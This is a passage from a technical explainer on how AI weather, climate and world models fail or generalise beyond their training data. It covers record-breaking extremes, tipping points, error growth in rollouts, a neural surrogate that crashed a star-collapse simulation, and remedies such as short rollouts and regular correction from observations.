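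Ordinary testing would have missed the problem, because the version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't unusual when a storm is strong.

The training data also included low pressure, in many mid-latitude storms below 988 hectopascals. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that these storms didn't help because low pressure is much less closely tied to high wind in the middle latitudes than in the tropics, and the model needed examples with the right combination of pressure and wind.

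The model could learn about strong storms in one ocean from those in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still predicted that every Category 5 storm tested in that basin would intensify, and many of its forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hectopascals. It did about as well as the model trained on all the data for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, but was worse overall, perhaps because it had fewer strong storms to train on.

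In a real cyclone, the force from the pressure difference approximately balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. FourCastNet's storms violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, but that can't by itself explain why the version trained on only part of the data failed. The version trained on all the data violated the balance too, yet it forecast Category 5 storms fairly well.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

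In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai with 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 by 100 km box. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 mm. The northward wind and the humidity were each within their recorded range around Dubai, but their combination, which carried the moisture north, was outside its recorded range.

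A model could predict such an event by extrapolating from weaker local storms, or by applying what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type with as much rain in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether GraphCast used them, the researchers trained it further on data in which they capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

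This is good evidence that GraphCast relied on distant storms. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because capping the rainfall removes examples and also teaches the model that storms of this kind produce at most 30 mm. A fairer test would retrain GraphCast from scratch without those storms, as the cyclone experiment did with FourCastNet, but Sun and colleagues considered this too expensive.

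An event that is out-of-distribution for a city can still be in-distribution for the planet. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, makes this point about "record-breaking" events in general. This affects how we interpret any test based on local records, because the training data of a global model may include plenty of examples of conditions that are new to one place.

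There is also some evidence that learned models can go beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generates rainfall sequences. Its developers left out of training all 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and then generated 32 storms from the initial rainfall of each. Many of these fell in the excluded range. But StormGen had an easier task than a forecasting model, because the developers specified that it should generate an extreme storm and it didn't have to predict whether one was coming.

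Strong enough examples in the training data also don't guarantee a good forecast. Sun and colleagues looked at the five wettest Dubai-type storms in GraphCast's test years, each with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data included such storms with up to 126 mm, but the five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, partly because these models smooth out small-scale features. FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai was less smooth than its five-day forecast and reached 44 mm.

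### Record-breaking weather and the average of possible futures

We can't learn from case studies how often such failures happen. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on every local record in 2020, and GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on those of 2018 as well. A record is a value more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave could account for many of the heat records.

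Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Most of the AI models beat HRES over all weather, but HRES beat all of them on the records at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The AI models underestimated both the number of records and how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. They write that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap, and conclude that AI weather models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

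Two groups replied in October 2026 that much of this pattern would appear even if the models had no such problem. GraphCast, for example, trains by minimising squared error. If $Y$ is the uncertain outcome and $a$ the forecast, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(Y)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-a\big)^2$$

The forecast affects only the last term, which is smallest when $a$ equals the mean of $Y$. A perfectly trained model therefore predicts the average of all futures possible given today's weather (the conditional mean), which is milder than the most extreme of them. Pangu-Weather and FuXi minimise absolute error instead, which leads to the median of the possible futures, also milder than the extremes.

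Suppose that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The ideal forecast is 38 °C under either squared or absolute error, because the mean and median of a bell curve are the same. But if we look only at days that broke the record, this forecast looks bad because it is always more than 2 °C too low, and it looks worse the further the temperature exceeds the record.

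| Occasions selected | Probability | Average outcome | Ideal forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 15.9% | 41.1 °C | 38 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 41 °C | 6.7% | 41.9 °C | 38 °C | 3.9 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 38 °C | 4.7 °C |

The underestimate grows almost linearly with the margin, as in the results of Zhang and colleagues, even though nothing is wrong with the forecast. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this pattern alone is not evidence of a ceiling on what a model can predict.

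Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, add that HRES is a single physical simulation, so it doesn't shrink towards an average. This is true, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES did better. If a simulation's forecast were a random draw from the same bell curve, its forecasts would still average 38 °C on the days that turn out to break the record, and their scatter would add to the error. The root-mean-square error would be about 3.8 °C, compared with 3.2 °C for the ideal average, so HRES must have had some other advantage.

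Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was above the average of ECMWF's other simulations more than 80% of the time, whereas a randomly chosen simulation would be above it about half the time. HRES may contain extra information about those days, or it may forecast higher temperatures in general, which helps when only hot days are scored. To guard against this bias, Zhang and colleagues also scored the cases in which the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. Selection by outcome can't explain that result, although different models forecast records on different days.

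The choice of reference data is another possible explanation. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of the weather at the moment a forecast starts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for all models. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when the operational analysis was the reference. For wind records, HRES had the smallest errors with every combination of references. The evidence that these AI models really perform worse than HRES on records is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

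A forecast that is too mild can still be informative if it's reliably higher before a record than on other days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrates every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them. After recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES on every variable, type of record and lead time considered. The recalibration uses the same data as the scoring, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, so a forecaster might not achieve all of this gain on future records.

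### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the problem with averages by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to represent the range of possible futures. Wessel and colleagues compared them directly with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 simulations, using data on heat over land from 2022. Of that year's heat records, 39–45% (depending on lead time) exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, against 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI model from Google DeepMind.

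These percentages again cover only days when a record was broken, so a model that always predicted extreme heat would score very well. The Brier score also penalizes false alarms, because it averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none) over all days. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's.

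The physics-based ensemble missed records in large part because its simulations were too similar, particularly on the warm side. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, fitted to the forecasts of 2018 and 2019, and the share of missed records dropped to 9–16%, as good as WeatherNext 2. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than before the correction.

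The size of the AI models' lead also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which WeatherNext 2 had trained on. For 2022, that analysis contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the AI models no longer had a consistent lead. Against 5,778 weather stations, they still led consistently, but by less. There, 50–52% of station records exceeded every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

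This evidence doesn't show whether the AI models can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues say they haven't ruled out limits beyond the training distribution. They define records relative to 1979–2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the WeatherNext 2 model that produced the archived 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have been within the range of its training data, even at the same location.

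Van Velthoven and colleagues measured records against 1979–2021 and tested how forecasts performed as the margin above or below the old record increased. They scored four AI ensembles on the part of each forecast beyond the old record, counting both false alarms and misses. In two-day forecasts evaluated against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. When heat exceeded the record by more than two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, their advantage grew to 55–62%.

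That last result is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears, because only 28 cases of such heat occurred in the data and the physics-based ensemble predicted them about eight times too often. The AI models did better mainly by giving fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases that occurred, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The evidence for cold is more convincing, because 203 cases occurred beyond the same margin and all four AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble on those cases.

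For wind, the AI models' lead was smaller and less consistent. In two-day forecasts at the record itself, three of the four beat the physics-based ensemble by 16–19%, and the fourth was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at two standard deviations beyond the record, only one AI model still beat the ensemble. The results also depended on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored heat forecasts against the operational analysis, the three AI models trained only on ERA5 generally lost to the physics-based ensemble at the record, though most regained the lead at larger margins beyond it.

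Results for tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on the storms of 2025. FGN forecast a storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms. But its peak winds were too weak, while the ensemble's were within 10% of the reference on average. This fits the earlier experiment with FourCastNet, in which removing strong storms from the training data worsened forecasts of storm strength but not of storm paths.

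The weak winds in the AI models' cyclones may not come from a failure to extrapolate, because ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the models' storms were about as strong as those in ERA5, even after further training on the operational analysis, in which storms are stronger. The models may be copying a flaw in their data. They did learn the relation between wind and pressure well. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis.

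Overall, today's AI weather models handle many cases of record-breaking local weather, usually better than physics-based models for temperature. But the one experiment that removed a class of storms from the training data found that the model could not extrapolate to them. That experiment used an older model that gives a single forecast, and nobody has published an equivalent for WeatherNext 2. Zhang's group told Physics World that it is now testing probabilistic models on record-breaking events, using the same method as before.

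### A climate that keeps shifting

Developers can retrain a weather model every year. But a climate emulator, which is a learned model meant to replace a computationally intensive climate simulation, has to predict decades ahead, under conditions nobody has measured. It also has to accurately predict how often extremes occur, without today's weather as an input.

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an emulator on 100 years of data from a simple physics-based climate model, with no warming, and used it to estimate how often heatwaves of a given strength occur in France and the US Midwest. Its estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that recur every few decades. But the emulator was very useful for guiding the physics-based model. The researchers ran 400 physics-based simulations, used the emulator to predict which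 were heading for a heatwave, duplicated those, stopped others, and corrected the probabilities for this selection. The resulting estimates were accurate for events as rare as once in 50,000 years. With this method, a poor forecast by the emulator only wastes some computing time, because the physics-based model produces every heatwave used in the estimates.

Models can't yet be tested against observations of future warming. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose using the seasons instead. Summer is warmer and moister than winter but follows the same laws of physics, so a model trained on winter and tested on summer faces something like a warmer climate. To check this, they trained up to 200 small networks per region to predict monthly rainfall from temperature, moisture and a measure of pressure. They trained each design once on the cool season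 to predict the warm one, and once on 1979–1988 to predict 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that did better on the first task also tended to do better on the second. In the fourth, climate change had too little effect on the errors to rank the designs.

They then trained 336 emulators of clouds and other small-scale processes, each on one season in one region, and tested them on the other seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the error of a model trained on the test season. For every type of model, this ratio rose with the distance between the distributions of the training and test seasons.

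A physical formula for sunlight and heat radiation at the ground, with only 38 adjustable parameters, was the most robust to the change of season but less accurate than the networks within the training season. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues built a network with separate parts, such as one for clear skies and one for cloudy skies, and gave each part only the inputs relevant to it. This network was more robust than the other networks and more accurate than the formula within the training season. A new season mostly changes the mixture of clear and cloudy days, and each part had already learned the conditions it handles. However, the designers had to know the right way to divide the network in advance.

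Differences between seasons are an imperfect stand-in for climate warming. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air changes how heat escapes at a given temperature and humidity, and no comparable increase occurs between winter and summer. If a model's inputs don't include carbon dioxide, warming therefore brings some concept drift as well as covariate shift, and a test across seasons would miss the concept drift. Future summers will also be hotter than any season in the training data.

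Another test uses the climate of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's slightly different orbit changed how much sunlight each season received. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on about 290 simulated years of pre-industrial climate. They then gave it the surface winds and heat from a mid-Holocene simulation and compared its results with that simulation's ocean.

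The shift is mild by design, with at most 0.01% of the ocean's temperatures and salinities outside the training range in any region, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with doubled carbon dioxide. The emulator reproduced the large-scale pattern of changes near the surface, including changes in the seasons, but underestimated their size. It failed to reproduce the slow changes deep in the ocean. Lower squared error in the training climate did not always mean a better response to the new one. An emulator that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable for a much warmer ocean, but one that passes could still be unreliable there.

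### Systems with more than one stable state

So far, the conditions have changed while the system's basic behaviour has stayed the same. Some systems can settle into more than one long-run behaviour. Each of these is called an attractor, and the set of starting points that lead to it is its basin of attraction. A simple example is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x-x^3$$

$x$ settles at 1 from any start above zero and at −1 from any start below zero. Suppose all our data come from starts above zero. The system never crosses zero, so the data contain nothing about the other side. A rival law that agrees with this one above zero but has $dx/dt=x$ below it would fit even noise-free data perfectly. Under the rival law, $x$ falls towards minus infinity from any start below zero.

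A longer record will eventually contain more of the rare events within one regime, but it won't cover other basins of attraction, because an undisturbed system never leaves the basin it is in. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, proved that general-purpose learning methods without suitable assumptions about the system's structure will generally fail to recover its behaviour in regions they have no data from.

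The right assumptions can remove the problem. If we know that the law is a cubic polynomial, four exact measurements above zero determine it everywhere. If we know that it's symmetric, so that reversing the sign of $x$ reverses the sign of $dx/dt$, data on one side of zero also tell us the law on the other. Any method for reconstructing an unseen basin has to get its information from assumptions like these, or from other systems that the modeller believes are similar.

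Tipping points add a further difficulty, because here a gradual change in conditions can destroy the state that the data describe. Let an outside pressure $c$ push the system down:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x-x^3-c$$

As $c$ rises from 0 to 0.2, the upper stable state falls from 1 to about 0.88. A straight line through these values predicts 0.76 at $c=0.4$. But the upper state disappears when $c$ passes about 0.385, and the system drops to about −1.16. Lowering $c$ to 0.2 again doesn't return it to the upper state, because the lower state is stable there too.

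There may be some warning, because the system recovers from small disturbances more slowly as it nears the threshold. The recovery rate is 2 at $c=0$, about 1.3 at $c=0.2$ and about 0.2 at $c=0.38$. A model trained on good data could learn this trend and predict that the upper state will soon become unstable, but the trend alone doesn't determine where the system will go next.

Subel and Zanna could reconstruct most of their ocean emulator's response by adding up its separate responses to each surface forcing. That may be a fine approximation for a small shift like the mid-Holocene, but it can fail near a tipping point. In the example above, two pressures of 0.2 each lower $x$ by 0.12 on their own, so adding the responses gives $x = 0.76$, but applying both pressures together pushes the system past its tipping point.

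## How do small errors grow when a model is fed its own predictions?

A weather model that works in six-hour steps, such as FourCastNet, must run 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast. The first run starts from an estimate of the real atmosphere, and each later run starts from the model's previous output. This many-step prediction is called a rollout. Its errors can compound because an early mistake changes every later input.

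### The rollout bound

Let $x_t$ be the true state of a system at step $t$, and let $f$ be the rule that produces the next state, $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$. A learned model $\hat f$ approximates $f$, and its rollout, $\hat x_{t+1}=\hat f(\hat x_t)$, starts from the correct state. The error $e_t$ is the distance between $\hat x_t$ and $x_t$. Suppose the model's error in any single step is at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that shifting its input by some distance shifts its output by at most $L$ times that distance.

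Adding and subtracting $f(\hat x_t)$ splits the next error into two parts:

$$e_{t+1}=\big\|\underbrace{\hat f(\hat x_t)-f(\hat x_t)}_{\text{new error}}+\underbrace{f(\hat x_t)-f(x_t)}_{\text{old error, carried forward}}\big\|\;\le\;\varepsilon+L\,e_t$$

The rollout starts with no error, so the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon+L\varepsilon$ after two, and $\varepsilon+L\varepsilon+L^2\varepsilon$ after three. After $H$ steps,

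$$e_H\;\le\;\varepsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

If $L=1$, the sum is simply $H\varepsilon$. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved an early version that measures errors by the Wasserstein distance, and *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the proof for models that also take an agent's actions as input. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound gives these limits:

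| Steps | $L=0.9$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. When $L$ is above 1, old errors grow exponentially, and a more accurate model helps only a little. At $L=1.1$, for example, halving $\varepsilon$ delays the point at which the limit on total error reaches a given size by only about seven steps.

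The bound describes the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction. At $L=1$, fifty independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no bias would typically add up to about 0.07, while a constant bias of 0.01 would add up to the full 0.5.

### What the bound assumes

The "new error" in the derivation is the model's error at $\hat x_t$, a state the rollout visits, whereas ordinary testing measures the error at recorded states. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) explicitly requires both $\varepsilon$ and $L$ to hold on the rollout itself. Once a rollout leaves the training data, nothing guarantees that the model's one-step error is still small.

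Suppose a quantity always keeps its starting value, so $L=1$, and every recorded value lies between 0 and 1. A learned model wrongly adds 0.01 at each step in that range. Above 1, where it has no data, it also adds half the excess over 1. Tests on recorded values would find an error of exactly 0.01 per step, which would give a bound of 0.3 on the error after 30 steps. But a rollout from 0.9 crosses 1 after ten steps, and by step 30 its error is about 67.

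We could try to avoid the problem by splitting the error the other way, adding and subtracting $\hat f(x_t)$. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (2024) proves this version, in which $\varepsilon$ has to hold only on the true path, where we can measure it. But $L$ is now the sensitivity of the learned model, and it has to hold at the predicted states too. In the example, that sensitivity is 1 within the range of the data and 1.5 above it, so we still need an assumption about unseen states, now about $L$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

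A rollout can cause its own covariate shift by drifting to states for which the model had no training data. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, distinguishes running a model for more steps from running it on unfamiliar states, and notes that researchers often conflate the two because long rollouts tend to involve both.

### Chaos limits even a perfect model

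In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two states grow exponentially on average, so a forecaster with a perfect model still loses the true path if the starting measurement is slightly off. The average growth rate is the Lyapunov exponent, $\lambda$. An initial error $\delta_0$ grows to roughly $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}$ and reaches a size $\Delta$ after

$$t\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

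The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

A standard example is the rule $x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$ for numbers between 0 and 1. Small differences double at each step on average, so $\lambda=\ln 2$ and the Lyapunov time is about 1.4 steps. An initial error of one ten-billionth makes the forecast useless after about 33 steps, and measuring the starting value ten times more accurately adds only about three steps. The curve's steepest slope gives $L=4$, so the bound allows errors to quadruple at every step rather than double.

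The long-run statistics of this system are much easier to predict than its path. From almost any starting value, $x$ spends about 20% of its time below 0.1. A weather forecast has to get the path right, but a climate emulator only has to get the statistics right. Success at one doesn't ensure success at the other. For example, a model with a tiny upward bias might forecast the next few steps very well and still get the long-run average badly wrong.

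Errors caused by chaos also look different from errors caused by leaving the training data. A perfect model of the chaotic rule always predicts values between 0 and 1, so its errors stop growing at about the width of that range. Its wrong predictions are still values the system can produce, whereas the rollout in the earlier example reached values that never occur. This limit on error growth may be why many learned models of chaotic systems remain stable for a long time. Köhler writes that rollouts eventually diverge on hard enough problems, but that quite long stable rollouts are achievable when the system's statistics don't change over time. He considers systems that neither repeat nor keep constant statistics the truly challenging ones.

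### An accurate network that crashed a simulation in two steps

Engineers often train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate a computationally demanding part of a simulation. In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) trained one for a simulation of a collapsing star, where it replaced the routine that computes how neutrinos exchange energy and momentum with matter. On held-out data, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.98 for one output, the electron fraction, and 0.87 to 0.94 for the others. When they put it into the running simulation, the simulation crashed within two steps.

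That is too fast for gradual drift. The energy of the matter hardly changes in most steps, and the network's error was about 5,500 times the typical true change. The simulation then computes density from energy, and a 5% error in energy cut the density about a hundredfold. The 0.98 also overstated the network's accuracy, because it described a different output and the held-out data came from the same simulated collapse as the training data. On a new run at higher resolution, the $R^2$ for the change in energy was between 0.06 and 0.32.

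Thümmler and Kuroda solved this first problem by having the network predict entropy and computing the energy from it with the exact equations. The simulation then lasted 102 steps before a slower failure ended it. By then, the network's predictions had taken the simulation to states 73 times further from the real data than real states are from one another. Entropy reached 62, compared with a maximum of 7.8 in the real data. The bound's assumption leaves out this kind of failure. The original simulation code ran without trouble through a later phase in which the networks failed, which suggests that the networks caused the instability.

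One-step accuracy did not help in choosing between networks. Across fourteen networks, those with larger one-step errors lasted longer, but only because one type of network had both larger errors and longer runs. Within each type there was no clear relation. Two versions of one network had errors within 3% of each other but lasted 56 and 397 steps. In another test, Thümmler and Kuroda ran identical weights through two pieces of code whose results differed only by rounding, at about the sixteenth digit. One run passed 2,000 steps and the other crashed at step 293. Any remedy therefore needs to be tested over several training runs.

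### World models that explode

Many AI agents use a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to the agent's actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents use these models to compare plans before acting, practise on imagined experience, or evaluate possible behaviour. All three uses may involve rollouts of many steps.

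In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained world models on recordings of a simulated running robot. The predicted states grew uncontrollably after about 10 steps without layer normalisation, but stayed bounded for hundreds of steps with it.

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size. In these models, the network predicts the change from one state to the next by multiplying $k$ rescaled numbers by a matrix of weights $W$. Together, the rescaled numbers always form a vector of length $\sqrt k$, so no step can change the state by more than $\sqrt k\,\|W\|$, however strange the input. After $H$ steps, the expected prediction is at most $H\sqrt k\,\|W\|$ from its start. This rules out exponential growth, but a prediction within that distance can still be wrong.

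### Short rollouts from real states

The simplest remedy is to stop early. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which starts many short rollouts from states the agent has really visited and trains the agent on the results. Its theory limits how much worse the agent can do in reality than in these rollouts. Up to a constant factor, the limit is

$$\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}$$

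Here $k$ is the length of the rollouts, $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's one-step error, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is how far the agent's behaviour has changed since it collected the data, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), longer rollouts reduce the penalty for changed behaviour but increase the penalty for model error. With $\gamma=0.99$, the best length is about 70 steps if $\varepsilon_m$ is half of $\varepsilon_\pi$, and less than one step if the two are equal.

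Stopping a rollout early can make an agent short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the agent considers only its immediate reward. To avoid this, agents add a learned estimate of the total reward after the rollout ends. These estimates are often too high for actions missing from the data.

Ni and colleagues argue for long rollouts because they depend less on the estimated value of the final state. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. They trained 100 world models and ended a rollout only when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the recorded data. Rollouts typically ran for 64 to 512 steps. The average score on twelve simulated locomotion datasets was 80.1, compared with 22.5 under a stricter threshold that ended rollouts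 much sooner.

The gain is large, but it doesn't show that short rollouts are generally bad. Most methods that use them also penalise unfamiliar actions, which keeps estimates of later reward down, and Ni and colleagues had removed that penalty. The best method with both short rollouts and the penalty scored 83.6 on the same datasets. On maze tasks with sparse rewards, the long-rollout method averaged 28.8, while the best earlier method that used a world model averaged 64.9.

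### Training for the rollout

Another approach is to run the model for several steps on its own outputs during training and reduce the error of the whole sequence. This trains the model on inputs that contain its own errors, but it takes more computation because training has to trace the effect of each weight through every step. Adding small random noise to the training inputs has a similar effect and takes less computation. The model learns to return from slightly wrong states to the correct path.

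The recent evidence for these methods is mixed. Thümmler and Kuroda found that training on eight-step rollouts gave no measurable improvement for the period before the star's core rebounded. For the period after the rebound, a related method extended survival from 31 steps to 65, but it made one-step errors a few times larger, and the crash then came from a region that this training hadn't covered. They argue that noise mainly protects against random fluctuations, whereas their network had a steady bias. That may explain the small benefit, although they tested multi-step training, not added noise. The survey *World Models* (2026) is more positive about models that learn to repair sequences with different amounts of noise, and describes them as stable well past the length of their training sequences.

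Thümmler and Kuroda got much larger gains by collecting the states their network reached in its own runs, computing the correct next step for each with the exact solver, and retraining on the results. They also added a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its own fed-back outputs, which amounts to lowering the learned model's $L$.

| Network in the star simulation | Steps before a crash |
|---|---|
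| Original | 2 |
| Energy computed from exact equations | 102 |
| Also retrained on states from its own runs | 557 |
| Also penalised for sensitivity | 1,086 (median of five trainings) |
| Needed to reach the core's rebound | 53,203 |

These gains applied only to the early phase of the collapse. After the rebound, retraining on visited states reduced average survival from 64 steps to 6 and made all five of the tested networks worse. Thümmler and Kuroda think the extra data, which came from short and already unstable runs, taught the networks to correct those states but made them worse at handling ordinary ones.

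### Predicting the whole sequence at once

A model that directly predicts the state 50 steps ahead never receives its own output as input. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) compares the error of such a prediction with the upper bound on rollout error. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a direct prediction beats the bound if its error is below 11.6 for $L=1.1$, or below 0.1 for $L=0.9$. Beating the bound doesn't prove the direct model is better, since the rollout's actual error may be far below the bound.

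Experiments support the idea that errors compound when a model is fed its own predictions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained on imagined sequences of different lengths. Their performance fell clearly as rollouts of a one-step model grew from one step to five, and a model that generated the whole sequence at once had smaller compounding errors. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested models that describe future situations in words. With the same base model, data and training, a version that predicted the future state directly was more accurate at long horizons than one that predicted it step by step. When the researchers inserted a false fact, the step-by-step version kept carrying it forward, but its effect faded in a version that reasoned to the future state without feeding predictions back in.

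Predicting a distant state in one step is harder to learn, because the model has to capture the combined effect of many steps. Chaos still limits how far ahead it can predict. Many Lyapunov times ahead, a model trained on squared error will predict an average of the possible futures, like the weather models that underestimated record-breaking events.

### Predicting in a latent space

A model can also make its rollout in a latent space, a compressed description of the state that the model learns. This description may leave out irrelevant detail, which would give the model less to get wrong. Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, tested this by modeling a small four-rotor drone. They compared each model's rollout error with its error when it received the true past states. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the rollout error was about 2.4 times as large for a model that predicted the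 drone's state directly and 1.4 times as large for the latent model.

Much of the gain in accuracy, however, came from using the equations of motion to translate the latent model's output back into positions. Direct prediction had an average position error of 8.80 metres. The latent model's error was 5.56 metres when an ordinary network did the translation, and 1.43 metres when the translation started from the equations of motion and learned only corrections to them. The same change reduced the error of a latent model trained in a different way from 6.82 to 1.53 metres.

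Latent rollouts can still fail. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) shows examples from robot tasks in which one latent model drifts noticeably after 50 steps and is badly wrong by step 100. A new training method reduced the drift, though the comparison uses only a handful of example rollouts. Compression also creates a safety risk. Wang and colleagues warn that the latent description may lose information about a hazard and that people can't easily check what it contains.

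### Regular correction from observations

If new measurements reset the rollout every $m$ steps, the error can grow for only $m$ steps at a time. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=1.1$, a perfect reset every ten steps lowers the limit on the error over 50 steps from 11.6 to 0.16. Real measurements are imperfect, and an error of $e_0$ at a reset adds at most $L^me_0$ by the next one. If each reset is off by 0.05, the limit becomes 0.29.

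Weather services routinely limit the growth of errors by starting each new forecast from a fresh estimate of the atmosphere. Many times a second, the controller on Rao and colleagues' drone plans 15 steps ahead, carries out only the first action, and plans again from a new estimate of the drone's state. In outdoor flights, the drone followed its planned paths with average errors of 0.24 to 0.45 metres, 26–38% less than with a model that predicted the state directly. This remedy is unavailable when the future is too far off to observe, as it is for a climate emulator.

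A simulation has no outside observations, but it can go back to the exact solver. Thümmler and Kuroda ran one exact step after every 50 network steps, and the simulation still crashed at about step 557. The exact step started from a state that was already wrong throughout, so it couldn't restore the right one. They then sent every unfamiliar-looking grid cell to the exact solver. This prevented crashes, but typically about 97% of cells went to the solver, and with the time spent checking cells, the simulation ran slower than it would have without the network. In one such run, the exact solver handled 99.88% of the cells, but after 6,000 steps the density at the star's centre was still 19.9% too low.

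## How do errors compound when a model chooses actions?

A forecaster can stop a rollout from drifting by giving the model a new observation. That helps less when the model also chooses actions, because its mistakes change the real situation. If a self-driving car strays towards the kerb, its cameras may show its new position accurately, but the model's training data may contain no examples of a car that close.

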